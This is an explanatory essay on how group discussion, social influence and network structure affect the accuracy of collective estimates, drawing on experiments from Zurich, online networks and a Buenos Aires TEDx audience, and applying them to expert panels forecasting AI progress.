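# When group discussion improves or degrades collective estimates, and what this implies for experts deliberating about the future of AI

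## How a collective estimate is made and how discussion can change it

A collective estimate is a single number or probability that represents a group's view, such as a committee's forecast of next year's inflation or a specialist panel's probability that some technology will arrive by 2040. An organiser can get one in two basic ways. The first is to ask people separately and combine their answers with a formula, usually the mean or the median (the middle answer in order of size). Psychologists call these people a nominal group, since they are a group in name only. The second is to let people exchange numbers or arguments first, then take either a consensus or an average of their revised answers. People who do this form an interacting group.

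The best-known nominal group is a crowd at a county fair. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) describes how eight hundred people competed to guess the weight of an ox without meeting to discuss it. The statistician Francis Galton found that the median guess, 1,207 pounds, was within 1% of the true weight.

*Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments* (Hastie, Burrows and Xia, 2016) arranges procedures for making a collective estimate by how much information people share before reaching an answer. The scale runs from votes and averages, with the least sharing, to free face-to-face discussion, with the most. In between are structured methods such as Delphi, in which people revise their estimates over several rounds after feedback on the others' answers, and prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

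### Better than what?

Whether discussion helps depends on what one compares it with, and studies use three different comparisons, often without saying which.

For someone deciding whether to hold a meeting, the relevant comparison is between the group's answer and the average of the same number of separate answers. Two people's combined judgments usually beat one person's even if the two never talk, so a pair outperforming an individual doesn't show that discussion helped. *Whether two heads are better than one is the wrong question* makes this point about medicine and reports an experiment in which advanced medical students diagnosed simulated emergency patients, alone or in pairs. The pairs got 68% right and the single students 50%. The pairs also beat an equal number of students who worked separately and whose diagnoses were then combined by a formula, which is stronger evidence that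 discussion helped.

Comparing a group with its best member is a harsher test, and a group that beats the simple average can still fail it. In a 1989 forecasting experiment by Sniezek, which Collins describes in *Improving deliberation*, every form of group interaction reduced the error slightly compared with the simple average, by 0.8% when the group had to reach consensus and by 7.5% when it picked one member to decide. The groups' best members would have reduced it by 11.6% on their own. The groups seem to have been fairly good at picking the right person to decide, but that person then moved towards the group's average after the discussion and became less accurate. Hill's 1982 review of fifty years of research, which Collins summarises in *Group deliberation*, found that groups were typically about as accurate as their second-best member.

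Comparing the crowd with its best member is somewhat unfair, though, because nobody knows who that is until the answer is known, and being the best on a single question is partly luck. Simoiu and colleagues put 1,000 questions to nearly 2,000 people online. On a typical question, the crowd's answer was more accurate than about 65% of the individual answers. Over whole sets of 20 questions on one topic, the crowd did better than about 85% of individuals, because even the best individuals sometimes did badly.

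The remaining comparison is between each member's own estimates before and after discussion. Stern, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2017) point out in *How Much Group is Necessary?* that researchers normally can't make this comparison, because they ask people to estimate alone and then in a group, but not alone again afterwards. An earlier study by Schultze and colleagues alternated individual and group estimates of the distances between European capitals. After the first group round, the weaker members' own estimates improved sharply, while the best members' stayed as good as before. Stern and colleagues found that one group round was enough for a lasting gain, and that people mainly learned the plausible range of answers. It is much easier to explain why New York cannot have 200 million inhabitants, when the whole United States has about 320 million, than to settle whether the city has six million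 or seven.

Researchers can make all three comparisons in one study by having people estimate alone, then together, then alone again. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* used this design with 125 groups of four.

### The error identity

A short piece of algebra connects the accuracy of a group's average to the accuracy of its members. Write T for the true value, x for one member's estimate and m for the mean of all the estimates. Each member's miss splits into two parts:

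x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term, 2(x − m)(m − T), averages to zero, because the members' deviations from their own mean cancel out. That leaves

**average individual error = group error + diversity**

Average individual error is the mean of the squared differences between each member's estimate and the true value. Group error is the squared difference between the mean estimate and the true value. Diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the true value is 100 and four people estimate 60, 80, 110 and 190.

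| Estimate | Squared distance from the truth (100) | Squared distance from the group's mean (110) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 400 | 900 |
| 110 | 100 | 0 |
| 190 | 8,100 | 6,400 |
| **Mean: 110** | **Mean: 2,550** | **Mean: 2,450** |

The group's mean misses by 10, so its squared error is 100. The members' average squared error is 2,550, which is the group's 100 plus 2,450, the variance of their estimates. The group did far better than its members did on average, and exactly as well as its best member, who guessed 110.

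The social scientist Scott Page named this the Diversity Prediction Theorem. Part of it also holds for other measures of error. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the average beats a randomly picked answer, in expectation, under any strictly convex measure, roughly one in which each further step away from the truth adds more to the error than the last. The exact equation is specific to squared error.

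In *Making the Difference*, Page concludes from this equation that diversity matters just as much as accurate individual models. That is right as arithmetic, since the two terms carry equal weight. But becoming more diverse does not necessarily lower a group's error, because changing diversity usually changes average individual error too. If the estimate of 190 is changed to 270, diversity rises from 2,450 to 6,850, but group error also rises, from 100 to 900. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes the same objection with an example in which diversity somewhat more than triples while squared error grows more than fortyfold. Diversity can never exceed the members' average squared error, so the members of a very diverse group must be far off on average.

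*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the group need not beat most of its members. If the true value is 100 and three people say 100 while a fourth says 180, the mean is 120 and three of the four did better. The identity also holds for any set of numbers, whether people reached them independently or copied them from each other, as *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes. So the algebra alone cannot show that discussion does harm by reducing diversity.

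It does explain why studies of discussion can seem to contradict each other. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, apply the identity before and after people communicate and subtract:

change in individual error = change in group error + change in diversity

People who communicate nearly always converge. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 trials from six published experiments and found that the diversity of estimates fell in 90% of them and rose in 9%. Whenever diversity falls, the members' average error improves more, or worsens less, than the group's error.

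In the simple model that Pilgrim and Becker use, each person revises by taking a weighted average of their own estimate and other people's. If everyone has equal influence, the group's mean doesn't change. If influence is unequal, the mean moves towards the people who have more of it. For example, if the member who said 190 is a forceful talker with twice the influence of each of the others, the mean moves to 126, and the four might end up at 120, 124, 128 and 132. Group error would then have risen from 100 to 676, while average individual error would have fallen from 2,550 to 696. Researchers could truthfully report that discussion made the group worse or that it made the members better, depending on which error they measured.

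The two members who began at 60 and 190 ended nearer to the truth, but the two who began at 80 and 110 ended further away. The average squared error hides this because squaring gives most of the weight to the person who was 90 off. Pilgrim and Becker therefore also counted how many people improved. When people had talked freely or exchanged numbers on an equal footing, those who revised were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in groups whose mean had become less accurate. Where a few central people had most of the influence and the group got worse, members who revised did no better than chance.

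A group's estimate can improve even if its most influential member is not the most accurate. Doubling the weight of the member who said 60, who was off by 40, moves the mean from 110 to the true value of 100, because that member's error was in the opposite direction from the group's. Doubling the weight of the member who said 110, the most accurate of the four, leaves the mean unchanged because 110 was already the mean.

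### If separate judgments are truth plus noise

The identity describes errors after the fact. To decide in advance whether people should talk, we need a model of what their separate judgments contain. The two standard models lead to nearly opposite recommendations.

In the noise model, each person's estimate is the true value plus an independent random error. Some people guess high and others low, so averaging cancels much of the error. If a typical member's expected squared error is 1,600 (a miss of about 40), the mean of four such members' estimates has an expected squared error of 400, and the mean of a hundred has one of 16.

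All this depends on the errors being independent. Page gives the general formula for n people:

expected group error = (shared bias)² + variance/n + ((n − 1)/n) × covariance

Shared bias is a tendency to err in one direction that all members have in common, and covariance measures how much their errors vary together. Adding people shrinks only the middle term, so averaging more estimates removes neither shared bias nor covariance. Rowe (1996) lists much the same factors for what he calls statistical groups: the number of judges, the validity of each one's judgment and the correlation between their judgments.

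In this model, discussion can do harm by spreading one person's error to the whole group. Suppose three of the four members adopt the fourth's number. Variance and covariance are now both 1,600, the formula gives 400 + 1,200, and four people are no more accurate than one. Discussion does harm when it moves the mean for a bad reason, but convergence itself is harmless. If all four instead move to the mean of their original answers, their errors are also perfectly correlated, but each is much smaller. Variance and covariance are both 400, the formula gives 100 + 300, and the group is exactly as accurate as before.

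The 2011 Zurich experiment popularized the worry that seeing other people's estimates can make a crowd less accurate. Simoiu and colleagues found a version of this effect: a crowd whose members saw the group's running answer before giving their own did worse than one whose members saw nothing. Showing people the three most recent answers, or the three most confident ones, made little difference. One plausible reason the running answer hurt accuracy is that it carries the first few people's errors forward to everyone who answers later.

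### If separate judgments carry private evidence

The noise model fits people guessing the number of beans in a jar better than it fits a panel of specialists, who differ mostly because they know different things. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, object that it treats forecasters as if they all applied the same procedure to the same data and made many small errors. In their alternative, each forecaster reports a sensible probability based on a private part of the evidence.

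They illustrate it with two coins in a basket, one fair and one with two heads. Someone draws a coin and flips it. Two forecasters each see one flip come up heads and estimate the probability that the coin has two heads. Each correctly answers 2/3, whether they saw the same flip or different flips of that coin. The right combined answer is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different ones.

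The gap gets large with more people and a rarer event. Suppose three experts are estimating the chance that a company will fail this year, when about 10% of such companies do. One has seen the accounts, another knows the terms of its loans, and the third has talked to its suppliers. Each has found something that is three times as likely to turn up if the company will fail as if it will survive (a likelihood ratio of 3), and the findings are independent of each other once one knows whether it fails. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. One finding multiplies the odds by 3, to 3 to 9, so each expert says 25% and the average is also 25%. But somebody with all three findings would multiply the odds by 3 three times, to 27 to 9, and say 75%.

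Averaging can't bring the group to 75%, because a mean, a median or any weighted average of three identical numbers is that same number. The forecasts have zero diversity, which looks like reassuring agreement, but the group is 50 points short of what its members jointly know. Extremizing moves an average away from 50% to make up for evidence that averaging fails to add. It would help with the coins, but it would push this forecast below 25%, further from the right answer.

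Now suppose instead that all three experts have read the same set of accounts and nothing else. They have only one finding between them, so 25% is right, and a group that treated it as three findings would say 75% and be just as wrong in the other direction. Nobody can tell from the estimates alone whether the experts share one finding or have three different ones. Somebody has to ask the others what their estimates are based on, and this is the strongest case for discussion. Researchers call a problem a hidden profile when its best answer appears only once members put their separate facts together.

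Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, tested the two models on real answers from a forecasting tournament on international events and from 416 undergraduates who guessed the weights of 20 people from photographs. In both datasets, combining the answers on the assumption of private information beat the usual averages that assume noise. The photograph result is more surprising because all the students saw the same pictures, but Satopää and colleagues suggest that people can still attend to different parts of the same picture. Their model assumes that each forecaster is well calibrated, so that events given a 25% chance happen about 25% of the time, and many real forecasters are not.

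Variation in a person's forecasts means different things under the two models. Under the noise model, someone whose answers vary a lot is unreliable. Under the private-evidence model, more variation means more information, because a forecaster who knows nothing repeats the base rate every time, while one who knows a great deal moves far from it.

Real judgments surely contain some of each, in proportions that depend on the question. Hastie and colleagues expect discussion to help little when everyone has the same evidence, as with beans in a jar, or when nobody has any, as when American students estimate the population density of Switzerland. They expect it to help more when the evidence is spread across the group. Their favourite example is asking local students, who each know different lines, how many stations Chicago's elevated railway has. They also set aside puzzles whose solution is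 obvious once someone explains it. These fit neither model, and a group can solve them if just one member sees the answer.

An outside observer therefore cannot tell from a more extreme estimate alone whether discussion has improved it. A group that pools its evidence may rightly reach a more extreme answer than any member began with, but a group may also reach that answer by counting the same evidence several times or persuading itself without good reason. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the outcome and having a way to score estimates against it.

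### Keeping score, and why AI makes it hard

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 75% scores 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Statisticians call the score proper because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe rather than a more cautious or dramatic one.

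The Brier score is a squared error, so the identity applies to it directly. If three people say 20%, 50% and 80% and the event happens, their average score is 0.31 and their mean forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The difference, 0.06, is their diversity. The score also measures how much worse the wrong answer to the experts' dilemma is. If the evidence supports 75%, a forecast of 75% has an expected score of 0.1875 and a forecast of 25% has one of 0.4375. If the experts had all read the same accounts, the evidence would support 25% and the two scores would be swapped.

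A single result is weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy, since the company may survive even though 75% was the right forecast. Accuracy can be judged only over many resolved questions, and there are few of those about the future of AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. (By artificial general intelligence they mean, roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.) Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Nobody will be able to score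 either answer soon. A forecast of human extinction is even harder to score, because nobody would be left to do so if it came true.

So researchers have to judge accuracy by questions that resolve sooner. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, while those that resolve quickly are of debatable relevance. They suggest using both kinds and adding a stand-in that they call reciprocal scoring, in which organisers randomly divide forecasters with good records into separate teams and each team tries to predict the other's median forecast. This gives feedback within days, even on a question about 2050. Karger and colleagues treat it as a silver standard, to be trusted only as far as it is validated against real outcomes. They are right to be wary, because two teams with the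 same blind spot would predict each other very well even if both were wrong.

The shorter-term questions may not settle much either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI. Its post *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions have resolved and that the next batch is due in 2030. The correlations between participants' accuracy on those 38 and their views of the long-run risks were all close to zero, so accuracy so far gives little reason, for now, to prefer one side's estimate of the danger to the other's.

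## The 2011 Zurich experiment on seeing other people's estimates, and its successors

Nobody can yet score most forecasts about AI, so evidence on how people influence each other's estimates has to come from questions with known answers. In the simplest experiments, people see only each other's estimates. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known of these, conducted with 144 students in Zurich.

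The students sat in separate cubicles, twelve to a session, and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of the border with Italy and the number of murders in 2006. They answered each question five times. For two questions, which served as the control, they received no information between rounds. For two others they saw the average of the twelve answers from the previous round, and for the last two they saw all twelve answers. They could not argue for their estimates, explain them or use their status to influence others. Lorenz and colleagues paid for accuracy in every round, up to 1.40 Swiss francs for an estimate within 10% of the truth, and paid nothing for agreement.

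Most students guessed too low, and a few guessed far too high. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the mean first estimate was 2,644. The geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale so that a few huge numbers don't dominate, was 132. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured group error and diversity on the logarithmic scale, where the error identity also holds. On that scale the average was closer to the truth than the individual answers in 77% of cases, compared with 21% on the ordinary scale.

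### Convergence without a worse average

Lorenz and colleagues concluded that seeing other people's answers had undermined the wisdom of the crowd by making estimates less diverse, leaving the truth nearer the edge of the range of answers, and making people more confident without making them more accurate.

Students who saw other people's answers converged strongly, while those in the control group hardly did. Group error fell slightly, mostly in the groups that saw the average, but the fall was statistically significant in only some of the tests. The paper uses "social influence effect" to mean convergence with no matching gain in the group's accuracy, not a loss of accuracy. The small gain was partly luck. The geometric mean was too low on all six questions and the ordinary mean was too high on all six, so showing students the ordinary mean pulled their answers up towards the truth.

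Lorenz and colleagues measured whether a group's answers still surrounded the truth by, in effect, counting the answers above and below it and taking the smaller count. A group of twelve scores 6 if its answers are evenly split and 0 if they are all too low. Groups that exchanged answers scored about one point lower than the controls.

This can happen without making anyone less accurate. The four people in the earlier example said 60, 80, 110 and 190 when the truth was 100. If each moves three quarters of the way to their mean of 110, their answers become 97.5, 102.5, 110 and 130. Only one answer is now below the truth instead of two, so the score drops from 2 to 1. Yet the mean is still 110, three of the four are closer to the truth, and the fourth hasn't moved.

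The students also rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after their first and last answers, and confidence rose significantly more among those who had seen other people's answers. Lorenz and colleagues call this a boost without any improvement in accuracy. That is true of the group, but Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that the students' own estimates had become more accurate, so some extra confidence in them was justified. Lorenz and colleagues compared the rise in confidence with the group's accuracy and range, but to show that it was excessive, they would have had to compare it with the fall in individual error.

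In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut (2011) accepts that individual error fell, and notes that it had to, since diversity fell while group error stayed roughly constant. He describes a danger to outsiders who consult the group. Someone who hears a range of confident opinions will tend to assume that the truth lies within it. That is a reasonable guess about first answers but a much worse one about fifth answers, and the outsider may not know which they are hearing. This is the part of the Zurich result that holds up best, but the experiment is often remembered as showing more. Simoiu and colleagues, for instance, incorrectly write that its participants converged on worse answers.

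### Equal influence, or one person at the centre

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether the effect depends on who sees whose answers. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar, the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. People first answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of their neighbours in a network and revised their own.

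Thirteen of the networks were decentralized, with 40 members each and four neighbours per member. Another thirteen, also of 40 people, were star-shaped. One randomly chosen person at the centre saw the average of the other 39 people's answers, and those 39 saw only the central person's answer. Nobody was told what kind of network they were in. Eight control groups of 40 revised their answers twice without seeing anyone else's. Network centralization measures how unequal people's positions are. On the scale used here, it is 0 in the decentralized networks and 1 in the star.

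The table gives the average distance (not squared) between the group's mean and the truth, in standard deviations of the first answers.

| Groups | First answers | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized networks | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Controls | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Star, centre's answer pulled towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, centre's answer pulled away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the decentralized networks, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 43% and the average individual's error by 23%, but the error of the mean also fell, by 10% overall and in 12 of the 13 networks. In the control groups, individual error fell by only 3% and the mean didn't change significantly, so most of the gain came from seeing other people's answers rather than from reconsidering alone.

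The median's error also fell, by 12%, but this was partly due to the kind of question asked. When most people guess low and a few guess very high, the median lies below the mean, so people who converge on the mean pull the median up. This helps if the truth is also above the median. The mean and the truth were on the same side of the median in 21 of the 24 counting tasks, but in only 18 of the 35 tasks about percentages.

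Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a gain like this. The claim is plausible, but he bases it on simulations that use the Zurich data and his own model of how people revise their estimates, so it isn't independent evidence. The two experiments disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, estimates converged and individuals improved, and group error fell, though only slightly in Zurich.

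The star networks lost almost as much diversity as the decentralized ones, but on average their mean estimates became neither more nor less accurate. Each group's mean tended to move toward the central person's first answer, and the correlation between how far that answer lay from the group's mean and how far the mean then moved was 0.92. Organisers could not have solved this by putting a good estimator at the centre, because accuracy on one type of question hardly predicted accuracy on another (the average correlations in the paper's supporting information were 0.04 and 0.03).

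Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, add that the first estimates matter as well as the network. In the Zurich experiment, for example, a few enormous guesses had inflated the arithmetic mean so much that a randomly chosen student was usually closer to the truth. If the group had moved towards that student's estimate, its mean would usually have become more accurate.

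### Less accurate people revise more

Equal connections alone don't explain why the mean improved. In the weighted-average model from earlier, which comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person's new estimate is

w × own estimate + (1 − w) × neighbours' average

where w is the weight people keep on their own answer. More than 80% of revisions fitted this model, in that people ended up somewhere between their own number and their neighbours' average. Among those people, the average w was 0.63 in the first revision and 0.74 in the second. But if everyone in a decentralized network has the same w, the group's mean stays where it is. For it to move towards the truth, people with better answers have to hold on to them more firmly.

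People whose initial estimates were further off revised them more, with a correlation of 0.41 between error and revision. Some of this is automatic, because people with bad answers are usually further from their neighbours and so have further to move. Becker and his co-authors therefore compared people who were equally far from their neighbours' average, and the correlation was still 0.25. They call this partial correlation the revision coefficient. Within the decentralized networks, the mean improved more on tasks with a higher revision coefficient (a correlation of −0.71 with the change in error). In the star networks there was no significant relationship, presumably because the person at the centre outweighed everyone else.

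Suppose our four people see their mean of 110. The member who said 110 keeps that estimate, the one who said 80 moves a quarter of the way towards the mean, the one who said 60 moves halfway, and the one who said 190 moves three quarters of the way. Their estimates are now 110, 87.5, 85 and 130. The mean falls from 110 to about 103 and group error from 100 to about 10, although nobody knew the answer and people only moved towards the group. If the member who said 190 had refused to move, the mean would have risen instead.

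The 0.25 comes from comparing each person's revisions with that same person's usual ones. People therefore revised more on the questions they had got more wrong, and this was not simply because some participants were skilled and knew it. They seem to have had some sense of which questions they were guessing on. The tendency is real but not strong. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2025) reports correlations of only −0.12 to −0.19 between people's errors and the weight they kept on their own answers, using data from a 2019 experiment with Republicans and Democrats.

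### What moves the group's mean

The reanalysis by Pilgrim and Becker covers the Zurich data, the network data and four other experiments. In three of the six, people exchanged only numbers; in two they typed messages, and in one they talked face to face. People converged in nine out of ten trials. In those trials, individual error improved more than group error, or worsened less, by an average of about 0.64 of the initial variance. That gap follows from the error identity, so we can't use it to predict whether group error will fall.

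Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone moves halfway to the person who said 60. The estimates become 60, 70, 85 and 125, and the mean falls from 110 to 85.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group error | 100 | 225 |
| Average individual error | 2,550 | 837.5 |
| Diversity | 2,450 | 612.5 |

Group error has more than doubled while average individual error has fallen by two thirds. The person who said 190 accounts for all of that fall. The members who said 80 and 110 are now further from the truth than before, and the one who said 60 hasn't changed.

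Pilgrim and Becker show that the movement of the mean depends on just two things:

change in mean ÷ standard deviation of first estimates = centralization × correlation between influence and first estimates

Here influence is the share of the final mean that comes from each person's first estimate, and centralization is the standard deviation of those shares divided by their average. In the example, the member who said 60 has 62.5% of the influence and the others have 12.5% each, so centralization is 0.87. The correlation between influence and first estimates is −0.58, and the standard deviation of those estimates is 49.5. Multiplying the three numbers shows that the mean falls by 25. The mean doesn't change if influence is equal, because centralization is then zero, or if influence is unequal but uncorrelated with the first estimates.

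Whether the movement helps depends on whether the influential people are accurate and on whether they are average. Pilgrim and Becker call these tendencies "calibration" (not in the usual sense of the word) and "herding". Their equation can be rearranged as

change in the mean's miss = (A − B) ÷ (2 × original miss)

A is the average of members' squared errors weighted by influence, minus their ordinary average. B is the same difference for squared distances from the group's mean. A is negative when accurate members have extra influence, and B is negative when members near the group's mean do. In the example, the weighted squared error is 2,075 and the ordinary average is 2,550, so A is −475. The weighted squared distance from the mean is 2,475 and the ordinary average is 2,450, so B is 25. A − B is therefore −500, and dividing by 20 gives a change of −25, which takes the mean from 10 too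 high to 15 too low.

B is subtracted because a member can be accurate simply by being close to a mean that is itself close to the truth, and giving that member extra influence doesn't move the mean. If the member who said 110 has twice the influence of each of the others, A and B are both −490 and cancel out.

The halfway move also shows that a group can listen to a relatively accurate member and still get worse. The member who said 60 has a squared error of 1,600, well below the average of 2,550. As the others move towards that member, the mean reaches the true value of 100 after one fifth of the way and then overshoots it. Past two fifths, the mean is further from the truth than when it started. The mean is certain to end up closer to the truth, whatever the size of the move, only if the member is more accurate than the mean itself.

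Pilgrim and Becker couldn't test this part of their theory directly because they couldn't measure each person's influence in the six datasets. The revision coefficient is the closest thing to direct evidence for it.

They checked whether listening to others makes the most skilled people less accurate. To avoid mistaking a lucky first answer for skill, they ranked people by accuracy on other questions. Even the most accurate quarter were more likely to improve than to get worse, though the top quarter of participants is a much broader group than real experts.

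Their model also shows how far an expert should move toward the group mean. Suppose an expert's expected squared error is 400, the group mean's is 1,600, and their errors are independent. The expert should keep 80% of the weight on their own estimate, which reduces their expected squared error to 320. They gain from listening as long as they keep more than 60%. Experts whose errors are correlated with the group's, perhaps because they have all read the same papers, have less to gain.

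### If a panel on AI can see other forecasts

Suppose forty specialists estimate the probability that AI systems will be able to do most office work by 2035, and record their own answers before seeing the panel's median. The Zurich and network experiments suggest that they will converge and that their individual forecasts will improve on average, but that the panel's overall estimate won't change much. The overall estimate should improve if the less well-informed specialists move further than the others. That is less likely here than when people guess the number of sweets in a jar, because specialists have seen few long-range AI forecasts resolve, and those who refuse to move may have stronger convictions rather than better information. Forecasting AI is also hard, and Lorenz and colleagues found that the harmful effects were milder on easier questions and among people who were more confident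 in their answers.

The organiser should keep the specialists' first answers and report their range, because the narrower range after they have seen the median doesn't mean the future has become less uncertain. Moving towards the median also doesn't combine any separate evidence the specialists hold.

Showing people a running median before they give any answer of their own is riskier. Simoiu and colleagues found that the crowd did worse under this procedure. The Zurich students each gave a number before they saw anyone else's, whereas a specialist who starts with the running median never gives the organiser an independent estimate.

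A famous forecast would affect a panel much as the person at the centre of the star affects the group. Suppose the panel's average is 20%, a well-known researcher has said 60%, and everyone moves a quarter of the way towards that. The average becomes 30%, and the researcher, who isn't even on the panel, has as much influence on it as thirteen members put together. The move brings the average closer to the probability the evidence supports only if that probability is above 25%, and the organiser can't know whether it is. Asking for private answers first would only partly solve the problem, because many specialists will have read the famous forecasts before joining the panel.

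## Small groups that talk before they estimate: the Buenos Aires crowd experiments

People in the Zurich and network experiments saw each other's numbers but couldn't ask how they were reached. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let the audience of a September 2015 TEDx event in Buenos Aires talk to each other, and the gain in accuracy was much larger.

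A researcher on stage read out eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower in metres, and 5,180 people had 20 seconds to write down each answer. The audience then formed groups of five, each with a sixth person who recorded the group's answers and took no part in the discussion. The groups discussed four of the eight questions and had one minute to agree on an answer to each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone. Many groups had incomplete data, so the main comparisons use only the 280 groups with complete data, or 1,400 people.

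### Four group answers against 1,400 separate ones

The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 people's first answers, even though four groups contain only 20 people. But one group's answer was not measurably better than the average of five separate answers, and two groups' answers were not measurably better than ten separate ones. The experiment therefore gives little support for discussion when only one group of five can be convened.

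The number of groups matters because averaging reduces scatter but not shared bias. Suppose individuals' separate answers are 40 too low on average, with a variance of 10,000, while groups' answers are 20 too low on average, with a variance of 3,200.

| What the organiser averages | Squared bias | Remaining variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 separate answers | 1,600 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
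| 1,400 separate answers | 1,600 | 7 | 1,607 |
| 1 group's answer | 400 | 3,200 | 3,600 |
| 4 groups' answers | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |

Averaging 1,400 people already removes almost all the scatter, so even a million people would still have an expected squared error of 1,600. A single group has less bias but a lot of scatter, because one group may settle on a high answer and another on a low one. Averaging four groups removes three quarters of that scatter.

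These figures are invented, but the experiment showed the same pattern. The groups' answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first answers, though the evidence is fairly modest (p = 0.03). People's estimates converged within each group, while the group averages moved further apart from one another.

This is also why the groups have to be independent. If all four groups had overheard the same persuasive speaker and made the same mistake, averaging their answers would remove none of the scatter, and the expected squared error would still be 3,600. Navajas and his co-authors tested a version of this using the answers people gave alone after the discussion. The average answer of five people drawn from five different groups was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 people before any discussion. Across crowds of different sizes, drawing each person from a different group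 reduced error by 26% compared with drawing whole groups.

The gain doesn't seem to come from answering a second time. On questions the groups hadn't discussed, averaging second answers instead of first answers reduced error by less than 3%. Navajas and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the groups' accuracy with any of seven simple formulas, such as taking the median of the five first answers or adopting the most confident member's answer. They then repeated the experiment with 100 students and asked how the groups had reached agreement. On average, the students rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10, and rated following whoever sounded most confident between 6 and 7, depending on the question. However, people can misjudge how they were persuaded, and the students may have favored the first description because it is more flattering.

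Some of the paper's p-values are as small as 10⁻⁹⁶, but they come from repeatedly sampling the same audience's answers to the same four questions, so they cannot show that other questions would give the same result. Although the student groups answered the same questions too, they are better evidence that the finding wasn't a fluke of one evening, because the average of four of their answers was also more accurate than the average of the whole TEDx audience.

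A follow-up experiment used questions about future events instead of trivia. Small groups of untrained citizens made predictions alone and then agreed on a prediction together. The average of two agreed predictions was more accurate than the average of 100 individual ones, and the discussion also made people's own predictions more accurate. This result matters more for forecasting than the result from the Eiffel Tower question, because no group member could have remembered the answer.

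### Breaking the question into parts

Nobody recorded the group discussions in the TEDx audience, but the 2026 preprint *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* reports an experiment that kept a written record. In it, 125 groups of four discussed each question in a chatroom for up to five minutes. Here a single group's answer did beat the average of its members' first answers, perhaps because the groups had more time.

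Ten trained raters read the conversations and scored, from 0 to 10, how much each group relied on two strategies. One was to share first guesses and combine them. The other, Fermi estimation, was to break the quantity into simpler parts, make a rough estimate of each and calculate the answer. Groups that relied more on Fermi estimation had lower error (the correlation was only −0.20), even though they hadn't started with better guesses.

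One group had to estimate the number of steps in the staircase inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk. Someone suggested that the monument was about 70 metres tall, which surprised two others, one of whom had guessed only 100 steps. Someone else compared it to a building of 20 floors. With 10 steps to a floor, that gives

20 floors × 10 steps per floor = 200 steps

A member objected that 15 steps per floor was more realistic, which gives 300. The group thought that seemed too many and settled on 250. The correct answer is 206.

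Nobody in the group knew the number of steps in the Obelisk, but they had climbed stairs in other buildings. Breaking the question into smaller ones let them use what they knew and gave them numbers they could check. The member who had guessed 100 could now see that this would mean only five steps per floor, which is too few. If that person had seen only the group's average, they would have had reason to guess higher but wouldn't have known what was wrong with their answer.

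The same conversation shows the method's weaknesses. The first calculation was almost exactly right, but the group moved away from it after an objection that was sensible for an ordinary building. Errors in the parts also multiply. If the number of floors is 20% too high and the steps per floor 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low, but if both are 20% too high, it is 44% too high. The method isn't always needed, either. Another group in the preprint bargained over its members' guesses and also ended up at 250.

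To test whether decomposition causes the improvement, the researchers randomly assigned 60 new groups (240 people) to watch one of two instruction videos. Half the groups learned to break the problem into parts, and half learned to share and combine their first guesses. The groups taught to break up the problem were more accurate, but the difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = 0.04). Their answers beat 73% of their members' first guesses, compared with 63% in the other groups. Every group received instructions, so this experiment can't show whether teaching people to decompose a problem beats ordinary discussion.

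Another 160 people learned the Fermi method. Half used it in groups of four, and half used it alone, typing out their reasoning in an empty chatroom. Individual error fell by 0.69 standard deviations in the groups and by 0.28 among people working alone. Phrases such as "too much" and "better" were also more common in the groups' conversations, which suggests that people were correcting each other's numbers.

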